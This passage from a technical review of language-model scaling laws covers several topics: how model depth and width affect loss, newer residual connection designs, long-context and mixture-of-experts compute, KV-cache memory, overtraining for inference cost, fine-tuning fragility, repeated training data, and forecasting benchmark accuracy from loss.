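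For the Chinchilla models, this gives a ratio of about 64. Any ratio between about 20 and 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%. By the same theory, 5% of the reducible loss corresponds to about a quarter of the compute. The ratios of the three Llama 3 models, between 102 and 130, all fall inside that range.

The best ratio is constant in this theory, but Levine and colleagues expected it to rise with model size, and it did rise between 50 million and 1.5 billion parameters in the CompleteP experiments. The difference would matter most for models far larger than any in these experiments.

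The 2020 finding therefore holds for the loss of standard transformers. A moderately unusual shape raises the loss only slightly, and deep models do better than the early experiments suggested, but an extreme shape can still waste a large share of the compute.

### New connections between layers

The finding does not hold for every kind of transformer. In the standard design, all blocks add their outputs to a single running vector, and later blocks often change it only slightly. Among newer designs, hyper-connections keep several running vectors and learn how to mix them, while full attention residuals let each layer draw on the outputs of all earlier ones.

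In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ten designs in several shapes with about 400 million parameters, and tuned the learning rate for each design. The table gives the loss for three of the designs.

| Design | 16 layers, width 1,216 | 32 layers, width 896 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.759 | 2.782 |
| Full attention residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 |

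The standard design got worse as it became deeper and narrower, while the other two kept improving up to 70 layers with a width of 640.

Models with equal parameters can still differ in compute, however, because attention FLOPs grow with ℓd. By the operation count, the 32-layer shape takes about 7% more training FLOPs per token than the 16-layer one. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, 7% more compute lowers loss by about 0.012. The deeper shape lowered it by 0.030 with hyper-connections and 0.033 with attention residuals, so it is still better at equal compute. The case for 70 layers is weaker, because that shape takes about 22% more FLOPs than the 16-layer one, and that much extra compute would lower loss by about 0.034 under the same law. The deepest models also used the hardware less efficiently, so their running time grew faster than their FLOPs.

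Attention residuals still worked better with deeper shapes at 1.6 billion parameters, but hyper-connections no longer showed a clear benefit. The simpler variants that resemble those in Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 did best at 20 to 24 layers in the smaller test. *Depth Memory* (2026) reports another design whose predictions improved steadily with depth at 1.6 billion parameters, although it did best with moderate shapes at 400 million. Whether extra depth helps thus depends on how the layers are connected, though even the largest of these tests is small by 2026 standards.

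For standard models, the wide range of acceptable shapes lets developers choose one that runs fast. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that models of the same size can differ 3.5-fold in response time. They used a scaling law that includes shape to design a billion-parameter model that ran 1.8 times as fast as comparable open models at similar accuracy. But developers cannot choose the shape purely for speed. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) found that the loss rises when a model is too wide or too narrow, or when its ratio of feed-forward to attention parameters is too high or too low.

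### What a longer context buys

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on a token fell as a power law in its position within the 1,024-token window. Larger models improved faster as the context grew. But even modest models trained with only eight tokens of context had lower loss on the first few tokens than the largest 1,024-token models, because they could use all their capacity for short contexts.

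The reported loss is an average over all positions. Suppose the excess loss at position n is c/n^γ, where c and γ are constants. The average over a window of T tokens is then roughly:

c / ((1 − γ) × T^γ)

Cagnetta and colleagues measured a γ of 0.325 on simple stories. At that value, doubling the window would cut this part of the loss by about 20%. The benefit is smaller on real text once the window is longer than most documents.

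A developer could instead use the extra FLOPs for more parameters and training tokens. The next table compares the two options for Llama 3, supposing Meta had used 32,768-token windows instead of 8,192 throughout the main training stage. The value of the extra compute comes from the refitted Chinchilla law, applied to compute-optimal runs with similar amounts of compute.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 405B |
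|---|---|---|
| Extra training compute for the longer window | 38% | 12% |
| Loss reduction from spending it on parameters and tokens | 0.008 | 0.0015 |

The longer window is the better use of compute only if it lowers the average loss by more than the amount in the last row. If a tenth of the tokens came after more than 8,192 tokens of their own document, the loss on those tokens would have to fall by about 0.08 in the smaller model and 0.015 in the larger one. Long windows are therefore easier to justify in wide models and on long documents.

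Average loss can hide how well a model uses a long window, since a model that reads a whole contract may need to recall one clause. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) uses LongPPL, a measure that counts only tokens that are much easier to predict with distant context. The paper fits a scaling law to 109 training configurations with 31 million to 821 million parameters. The law has separate variables for the tokens from an initial stage with 4,000-token windows and those from a later stage with 32,000-token windows. *Context Scaling* (2026), a review of the field, reports evidence that LongPPL predicts long-context test scores better than ordinary perplexity does.

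Training with a longer window can also make a model worse at short texts. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), performance stopped improving, or began to fall, once the training window was about 15 to 32 times the average length of the test examples. For examples averaging 100 tokens, that is a window of about 1,500 to 3,200 tokens.

According to *Context Scaling*, only restricted scaling laws for context exist so far. One of them, from *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025), predicts task scores from training compute and prompt length. When fitted to prompts of up to 10,000 tokens, it predicted scores on longer prompts with errors between 0.006 and 0.067 on three tasks. But the user sets the prompt length, so developers cannot use this law to decide how to divide training compute among a longer context window, a larger model and more data.

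### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model needs two parameter counts, one for all its parameters and one for those used on each token. The two differ widely in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. It has 36 layers, a width of 2,880 and a vocabulary of 201,088. Each layer has 64 query heads and 8 key-value heads, all with 64 dimensions, and 128 gated experts with an inner width of 2,880. Each token passes through four of the experts in each layer.

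| Part | Calculation | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 36 × 3 × 2,880² × 128 stored or 4 used | 114.7 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Attention | 36 × 2 × 2,880 × (4,096 + 512) | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Vocabulary matrices | 201,088 × 2,880, two stored, one used | 1.2 billion | 0.6 billion |
| **Whole model** | | **116.8 billion** | **5.1 billion** |

Training takes about 6 × 5.1 billion = 31 billion FLOPs per token, plus the compute for attention scores. Using the total parameter count for N would overestimate this by a factor of 23. Doubling the number of experts to 256 would raise the total to 231 billion parameters and leave the FLOPs per token almost unchanged.

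Neither count alone determines the loss. In 2022 Clark and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a law to the size of a dense base model, N, and the number of experts, n:

log L = a log N + b log n + c log N × log n + d

Their version adjusts n slightly so that the benefit of more experts levels off. The interaction term made experts less useful as the base model grew, and with the best routing method the benefit would have vanished at about 900 billion parameters. But they trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, so the larger ones were short of data.

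Krajewski and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024 after varying the number of tokens and the size of the experts. They split each expert into G smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them, which gives the router more combinations to choose from at the same cost:

L = E + (a + g/G^γ)/N^α + B/D^β

According to this fit, a dense model would need 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs, and more than 40 times as much to match one trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The second figure is a long extrapolation.

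Direct comparisons have found smaller savings. In its developers' 2024 tests, OLMoE, an open model with 1.3 billion active and 6.9 billion total parameters, matched a dense model trained with about 10²¹ FLOPs while using about a third of the compute. Training was only about twice as fast, because OLMoE needed extra memory and communication. In 2025 the Ling team at Ant Group matched a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model, trained with about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, using less than a seventh of the compute. The team's model was also much sparser than OLMoE, with only 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters active, so the larger saving may come from sparsity as well as scale. If the saving does grow with scale, measurements of algorithmic progress depend on the compute at which researchers make them. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) examines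 this issue for forecasts.

More recent laws include sparsity, S, the share of experts that a token does not use. For gpt-oss-120b, S is 1 − 4/128, or about 97%. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) gives the form that Abnar and colleagues introduced in 2025:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + k/((1 − S)^δ × N^γ) + e

N is now the total parameter count. The fourth term lets the effect of sparsity depend on model size. At a fixed N, greater sparsity reduces the FLOPs per token, so the developer can use the saved compute for more parameters or more data.

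*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) fitted the same form to new runs and examined five compute budgets. At every budget, greater sparsity raised the best total parameter count, lowered the best active count and reduced the achievable loss. This agrees with Abnar and colleagues' findings. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* proposes a more detailed formula with separate total and active parameter counts. The formula fits that paper's own runs better than earlier laws do, but a test on someone else's runs would be stronger evidence.

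The best division of compute within each layer changes too. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that the best ratio of expert FLOPs to attention FLOPs rises as a power of total compute, with an exponent of 0.24 × (1 − S)^0.21, where 1 − S is the fraction of experts that are active. If a quarter of the experts are active, ten times the compute raises the ratio by about 50%. If one in 32 is active, as in gpt-oss-120b, it rises by about 30%. Scaling up a small model without changing its proportions would therefore give the experts too little compute.

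Theory does not yet explain why inactive experts help so much. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the error in which only active parameters improve the model's ability to fit the data. Adding experts without activating more of them raises this bound through a logarithmic routing term. In the experiments, however, adding experts this way lowers the loss, so the bound does not capture the main advantage of storing more parameters than each token uses.

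## Inference cost, overtraining and repeated data

A developer trains a model once, but users may then run it on trillions of tokens. Inference, which means running the trained model, takes about a third as many FLOPs per token as training. If the developer expects heavy use, it can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more text than in the compute-optimal split.

### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

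For each token that it reads or writes, the model uses 2N FLOPs on its weights. Attention takes another 4ℓd FLOPs for every token already in the context, where ℓ is the depth and d the width. With t tokens in the context:

FLOPs for the next token = 2N + 4ℓdt

Over a prompt and answer with T tokens in total, the average token has T/2 tokens before it, so the whole exchange takes:

total FLOPs = 2NT + 2ℓdT²

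For Llama 3 405B, 2N is 807 billion FLOPs, and each token in the context adds 8.3 million. Attention therefore takes more FLOPs than the weights once the context passes about 98,000 tokens. That is half the crossover length for training, because the average token in a training sequence attends to half the window. The table assumes a 1,000-token prompt.

| Length of answer | FLOPs for the weights | FLOPs for attention | Attention adds |
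|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 8.9 × 10¹⁵ | 5.0 × 10¹⁴ | 6% |
| 100,000 tokens | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ | 52% |

The longest answer has ten times as many tokens as the one above it but takes 13 times the FLOPs.

### The KV cache

These counts assume that the software stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in a KV cache. This works because the causal mask keeps earlier tokens from depending on later ones, so their keys and values never change. Without the cache, the model would reprocess the whole text for every new token. Writing 1,000 tokens after a 1,000-token prompt would mean processing about 1.5 million tokens instead of 2,000.

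The size of the cache follows from the model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 dimensions. Each head stores one key and one value per token, and each number takes two bytes at 16 bits, so the key-value cache takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes per token. A single conversation of 131,072 tokens takes 68 GB.

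Grouped-query attention has already made this cache 16 times smaller, because 16 query heads share each key-value head. DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the cache further. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 compresses all of a token's keys and values into one vector of 512 numbers and stores it with a 64-number key that encodes position. The query and output projections can absorb the matrices that would expand this vector, so the software never has to write out the full keys and values. The heads then work with longer vectors, which takes about 3.4 times as many attention FLOPs per cached token as using the full keys and values.

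| Model | Numbers stored per layer | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B without shared heads | 32,768 | 8.3 MB | 1,080 GB |
| Llama 3 405B | 2,048 | 0.52 MB | 68 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 (61 layers) | 576 | 0.07 MB | 9 GB |

Without shared heads, the cache for one long conversation would need more memory than the model's weights, which take 812 GB. Storing the cache at 8 bits halves its size. Sliding-window and linear attention layers store only a fixed amount, however long the text becomes.

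### Why memory limits generation

Each second, an H100 can read about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes from its memory and perform 989 × 10¹² FLOPs, or about 295 FLOPs per byte. To generate one token for one user, it must read every two-byte weight and perform two FLOPs with each. That is one FLOP per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Serving many users together helps, because the chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. With about 300 users, the arithmetic for the weights takes as long as reading them. But each user has a separate cache. How To Scale Your Model shows that when the cache is long, attention's FLOPs per byte read approach the number of query heads per key-value head, which is 16 for Llama 3 405B. Adding users does not raise this ratio, so memory bandwidth always limits attention during generation.

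A prompt token takes about as many FLOPs as a generated one but much less chip time, because the model processes all the prompt's tokens at once and can load each weight once for thousands of them.

Suppose 16 H100s with 80 GB of memory each serve Llama 3 405B. After loading the weights, they have about 468 GB left for caches, enough for 110 users with 8,192 tokens of context or six with 131,072. Ignoring communication between the chips, generating one token for every user takes:

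| | 110 users, 8,192 tokens each | 6 users, 131,072 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Time to read weights and caches | 24 ms | 23 ms |
| Time for the arithmetic at full speed | 6 ms | 0.7 ms |
| FLOPs per token | 0.88 × 10¹² | 1.89 × 10¹² |
| Time per token generated | 0.22 ms | 3.8 ms |

The longer context about doubles the FLOPs per token but raises the chip time 17-fold, mainly because memory can hold so few users' contexts at once. FLOP counts are therefore a poor guide to the cost of serving long contexts.

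Mixture-of-experts models need even more users at once. In gpt-oss-120b, each token uses four of the 128 experts in a layer. If the router chose experts at random, 100 users generating one token each would use 96% of the layer's experts, so the chips would read nearly the whole model while applying each expert to only about three tokens.

### Choosing a model size for its whole life

If users run a model on S tokens over its lifetime, training and inference together take:

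6ND + 2NS

This leaves out attention. The two parts are equal when S = 3D, which for Llama 3 405B means 47 trillion tokens served.

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, minimised this sum at a fixed loss. The fixed loss matters because users want a model of a certain quality, and the developer can provide it with a large model or with a smaller one trained for longer. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% smaller. Every training and inference token becomes 1% cheaper, but the model needs more training tokens to reach the same loss. At the optimum the saving equals the extra cost, which gives:

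α × A/N^α = (1 + S/3D) × β × B/D^β

When S = 0, this is the Chinchilla condition. The more tokens users will run, the larger the parameter term should be relative to the data term, which means training a smaller model on more text. The equation has no closed-form solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

The next table does the same with the refitted Chinchilla constants. Every model in it has a predicted loss of 1.960, matching the earlier 96-billion-parameter model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs.

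| Tokens served | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Inference FLOPs | Saving over the 96-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 billion | 1.7 trillion | 18 | 1.00 × 10²⁴ | 0 | – |
| 1 trillion | 79 billion | 2.1 trillion | 27 | 1.01 × 10²⁴ | 0.16 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| 10 trillion | 48 billion | 4.3 trillion | 90 | 1.25 × 10²⁴ | 0.97 × 10²⁴ | 24% |
| 100 trillion | 29 billion | 14.5 trillion | 500 | 2.54 × 10²⁴ | 5.82 × 10²⁴ | 59% |

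Light inference use hardly changes the decision. Sardana and colleagues found the same pattern with the original, faulty constants. In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data would save 28% of the total FLOPs for training and inference.

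The calculation weights training and inference FLOPs equally. But generation usually runs at much lower utilisation, so each of its FLOPs takes more chip time, and accounting for this would make the best model even smaller. The developer also has to estimate demand before training starts, and demand depends partly on the model's size, since a smaller model answers faster and may attract more users.

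The formula also implies that a model with fewer than about 14 billion parameters could never reach a loss of 1.960, because its parameter term alone would be too large.

The formula may be less accurate this far from 20 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss kept falling at every ratio they tried, up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and at most 1,000 for the others. But when they fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the benefit of further tokens, and no version of the fit described the longest runs of the smallest model well. The 59% saving in the last row is therefore probably too high.

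### How far developers overtrain

Training a model on more tokens than is compute-optimal is known as overtraining, although it is usually deliberate. Small open models have long gone far past 20 tokens per parameter:

| Model | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 7B (2024) | 6 trillion | 860 |
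| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 15.6 trillion | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B (2025) | 6.1 trillion | 870 |

By the refitted law, a compute-optimal model with the same loss as Llama 3 8B would have about 34 billion parameters and take 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train. Meta used 7.2 × 10²³ for Llama 3 8B, more than five times as many. Inference with the 8B model takes about 51 billion fewer FLOPs per token, so the savings match the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens. The true number is probably higher, since the law overestimates how much long training lowers loss.

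Developers of the largest 2026 models rarely publish their token counts. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts frontier models at up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio but gives no source. That would be about 2,000 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio for Llama 3 8B. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need 200 trillion tokens to reach it, about 13 times as many as Llama 3 405B used, so the figure is more plausible for models with few active parameters than for the largest ones. Patel and Han also give a second reason to overtrain: reinforcement learning requires the model to generate many answers, which takes less compute with a smaller model.

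Sampling many answers to the same question strengthens the case for small models. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same inference budget, so small models could make more attempts than large ones. A question counted as solved if any attempt was right. With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ training FLOPs, the best overtrained model beat the best compute-optimal one on all eight tasks. On a set of simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters solved 58%, compared with 18% for one with 901 million.

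The inference budget in that comparison allowed about 27 attempts by the small model and one by the large model. Counting a question as solved if any attempt is correct makes sense when a program can check the answers, as with code that has tests. A user who has to pick the right answer out of 27 benefits much less from the extra attempts. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and on the hardest tasks the better-scoring models solved at most about 1% of the questions.

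### Fine-tuning an overtrained model

A model that predicts text better can still be worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. Afterwards, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. It performed at the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion.

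They attribute this to the model becoming more sensitive to changes in its weights as pretraining continues. In models with 15 million to 90 million parameters, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The damage rose steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. Early in training, the model improves faster than its sensitivity grows, but eventually the sensitivity grows faster. Gentler fine-tuning delays that point, though the model may then learn less of the new task. OLMo models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

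Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem mainly to the falling learning rate. They examined two models whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Sensitivity to noise stayed flat during the constant phase and rose sharply when the learning rate began to fall. In one of the two models, SmolLM3-3B, forgetting during fine-tuning rose at the same time. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

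But the learning rate cannot be the whole explanation. In Springer and colleagues' small-scale experiments, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, yet the longer runs were more fragile. The longer runs also spent more updates at low learning rates, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate.

Changing the end of pretraining does seem to help. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) skipped the decay in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models could be worse after pretraining but were consistently better after fine-tuning. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), who include some of Springer's co-authors, used an optimiser designed to find weights that can change slightly without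 raising the loss much. It needs about twice the compute per update, so they applied it only to a final 50 billion tokens of a billion-parameter model that had already trained on 4 trillion. After fine-tuning on maths, the model lost 31% less of its earlier ability than one finished in the usual way.

When Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, the best ratio of tokens to parameters fell somewhat but stayed far above 20. Fragility is therefore a reason to change how pretraining ends, and perhaps to overtrain a little less, but the evidence doesn't support going back to compute-optimal models. The experiments mostly use small models, and none of them tests reinforcement learning.

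### Reading the same text again

The lifetime costs in the table are calculated for a developer who always has fresh text. Fresh text runs out much sooner for most languages and for specialised subjects such as mathematics, so the developer has to train on the same text several times. Each full pass through the text is called an epoch.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated passes are worth with about 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

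effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Each repeat adds a little less than the one before.

| Passes over the text | Worth this many passes over fresh text |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| Unlimited | 16 |

Four passes over the data became a common rule of thumb. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that a developer short of English text could add Python code to the dataset, which could double the effective number of tokens, even for natural-language tasks.

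A known weakness of their formula is its assumption that extra passes never hurt, although some did in their own experiments. With too many passes, a model overfits, meaning that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting other text.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore kept the Chinchilla formula, counted every repeated token in full and added a penalty. In its simplest form the penalty is c × R × N/U, where c is a fitted constant. It grows with each pass, and it is larger for a big model or a small dataset. They fitted the law to models with 15 million to a billion parameters, trained for up to 16 epochs, then tested the advice of three laws on 500 million unique tokens:

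| Law that chose the model | With 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Perplexity | With 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 390 million parameters, 8 passes | 18.95 | 700 million, 10 passes | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million, 6 passes | 18.65 | 950 million, 7 passes | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million, 5 passes | 18.48 | 2.2 billion, 3 passes | 17.73 |

Under the two older laws, doubling the compute made the model worse.

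This advice contradicts the 2023 paper by Muennighoff and colleagues, which recommended smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues attribute the conflict to the constants in the older fit, which came from DeepMind's runs and described Muennighoff's own single-pass runs poorly. With constants fitted to those runs instead, the reason for preferring smaller models disappears. But Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, using about 300 times the compute of Lovelace's largest test, and the smaller model performed better. The best balance between model size and number of passes therefore remains uncertain for large runs.

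Overfitting also depends on the training settings. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every update, which discourages memorisation. Ten times the standard amount cut the fitted penalty by about 70% but raised the loss of models that saw their text only once, so it helps only when the developer has plenty of compute and little text.

### The 2026 compute-data laws

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extended the formula to any kind of derived text, meaning text that the developer produces from the original, whether by repeating it or by having a model paraphrase it:

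L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived ones. The effectiveness η is the value of a derived token as a fraction of the value of a fresh one. As D′ grows, η falls towards zero and ηD′ approaches a ceiling of R* × D. R* was the same for every model in the 2023 law, but here it shrinks as the model grows and as fresh tokens per parameter increase.

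The law divides training into three regimes:

- **Compute-bound:** more derived tokens still lower the loss, so extra compute is useful even without new text.
- **Data-bound:** derived tokens have reached their ceiling, and only fresh text helps.
- **Model-bound:** the data term has almost vanished, and only a larger model can lower the loss.

Qin and colleagues fitted the law to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters, 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived tokens. The experiments took more than 250,000 H100-hours. Their constants give the following ceilings for repetition:

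| Parameters | Fresh tokens per parameter | Most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the fresh text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 20 | 14 |
| 600 million | 20 | 4.0 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 20 | 2.1 |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 20 | 0.6 |
| 8 billion (extrapolated) | 1,900 | 0.2 |

Under this law, the four-pass rule holds only for models with around 3 billion parameters and about 20 fresh tokens per parameter. Larger or more heavily overtrained models should be trained for fewer passes. The last row has the proportions of Llama 3 8B, for which unlimited repetition would be equivalent to adding only 20% more text.

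The extrapolated rows may be too pessimistic. For Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model, the new law implies that four passes raise the loss by about 2%, four times the increase they measured. The two teams used different text, which could explain some of the gap. When Qin and colleagues fitted their law to their two smallest sizes and predicted the loss for the rest, the typical error was about 8%. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, an 8% change in loss at 10¹⁹ FLOPs is equivalent to nearly quadrupling the compute. The direction of the trend is better established than the numbers, since Lovelace and colleagues also found that larger models tolerate less repetition.

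Paraphrasing beat repetition only for small models with little text. At 20 fresh tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better below about 50 million parameters and clearly worse above about 190 million. When extrapolated, the law predicts that paraphrasing has almost no value for models with at least 7 billion parameters and 80 or more fresh tokens per parameter.

Even for small models, the advantage that Qin and colleagues report leaves out the FLOPs used by the 1.7-billion-parameter model that wrote the paraphrases. Generating a token with that model takes about 19 times as many FLOPs as training a 30-million-parameter model on that token, although a developer can reuse the paraphrases to train other models. The result is also weak evidence about better kinds of synthetic text, because a stronger model could add knowledge or worked reasoning that the original lacks.

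### Strict filters and scarce text

Filtering out poor text leaves fewer unique tokens, so a stricter filter forces more repetition. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) compared training on the best 1% of documents with training on the next 9%. After 30 billion training tokens, the model trained on the smaller, better set had repeated it many times and had a loss of 2.80, while the model trained on the larger set had a loss of 2.33. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that unfiltered web text went from the worst dataset to the best as compute grew, and that this change came earlier for larger models.

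*Repetition over Diversity* (2026), however, found that small German models, with 350 million parameters, did better when trained on repeated, well-filtered text than on a random selection. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that training once on unfiltered text worked better than training many times on strictly filtered text, but that moderate filtering with some repetition would probably beat both. Mixture-of-experts models also overfitted faster than dense ones in these experiments, which matters because many current models use that design.

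Scarce text can bear more repetition when mixed with plenty of general text, as *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* also found. But choosing the mixture from small trial runs is risky, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), because the same proportions repeat the scarce text more in the full run. Suppose a tenth of the training tokens come from a maths collection of 10 billion tokens. A trial run of 20 billion tokens would use only a fifth of the collection, while a full run of 2 trillion would go through all of it 20 times.

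## Whether lower loss predicts better task performance

A developer can forecast a model's loss correctly and still not know whether the model will solve maths problems or write working code. Loss is an average over every token in a test set, and most tokens have little to do with any one skill. Suppose maths makes up 1% of the test text, and a change in the training data lowers the loss on that part by 0.5, a very large improvement. The average falls by only 0.005. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts the same drop from about 20% more compute, with no special gain in maths.

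Loss predicts task performance well when the models being compared share their training data. Lourie and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and others, who found that pretraining loss corresponds to task performance across changes in size, architecture and even tokeniser, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. Qin and colleagues found something similar in experiments with scarce text, where benchmark results plotted against loss fell on a single curve whether a model had trained on repeated text or on paraphrases.

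Loss predicts task performance much less well across different developers' models. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on general web text and compared that ranking with their results on six hard benchmarks. The rank correlation averaged 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also measured how each model predicted worked solutions to the problems, for example how often its top guess for the next token was correct. A weighted combination of 80 such measures reached 0.81. The comparison favors the combination a little, because the team set its weights using scores on other benchmarks. All 18 models had also been post-trained, which can make a model worse at predicting web text without making it worse at reasoning.

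### From compute to accuracy in two steps

Extrapolating accuracy directly is difficult because small models often score no better than chance. The two-step method avoids this problem by using the answer loss, the model's loss on the text of the correct answer given the question. This loss can fall while the model is still choosing wrong answers.

The first step fits a curve of answer loss against compute. The second maps answer loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

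accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here L is the answer loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the most a model can gain above b. L₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve, and k sets its steepness. Researchers can fit the second step to any models whose answer loss and accuracy they can measure, including models that someone else trained.

Meta used this method before training Llama 3 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the first step used only small models trained with up to 10²² FLOPs, while the second also used the older Llama 2 family. The forecast for ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, was only slightly below the actual score, although Llama 3 405B was trained with 3,800 times as much compute as any model in the first step.

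The second step required much less extrapolation, because the largest Llama 2 model had used about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs, a forty-fifth of the new model's compute. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was also easy to forecast by then. GPT-4 had scored 96% on it in 2023, and near the top of an S-curve an error in the answer loss has little effect on predicted accuracy. On a four-option test with k = 10 (an invented value), an error of 0.05 in the answer loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 9 points in the middle of the curve but only about 2 points at 96%.

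Unlike Meta's forecast, OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 went from compute to task performance in one step. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with automatic tests. OpenAI fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that pass, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended.

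For the GPT-4 Technical Report, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest HumanEval coding problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group and describes the others as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method could not have forecast success on problems that the small models never solved, because it needs a nonzero pass rate to extrapolate from.

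A more recent test of the two-step method also succeeded, over a shorter extrapolation. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) adapted Meta's approach and trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used in the fit. The model's answer loss and combined benchmark score both lay on the predicted curves.

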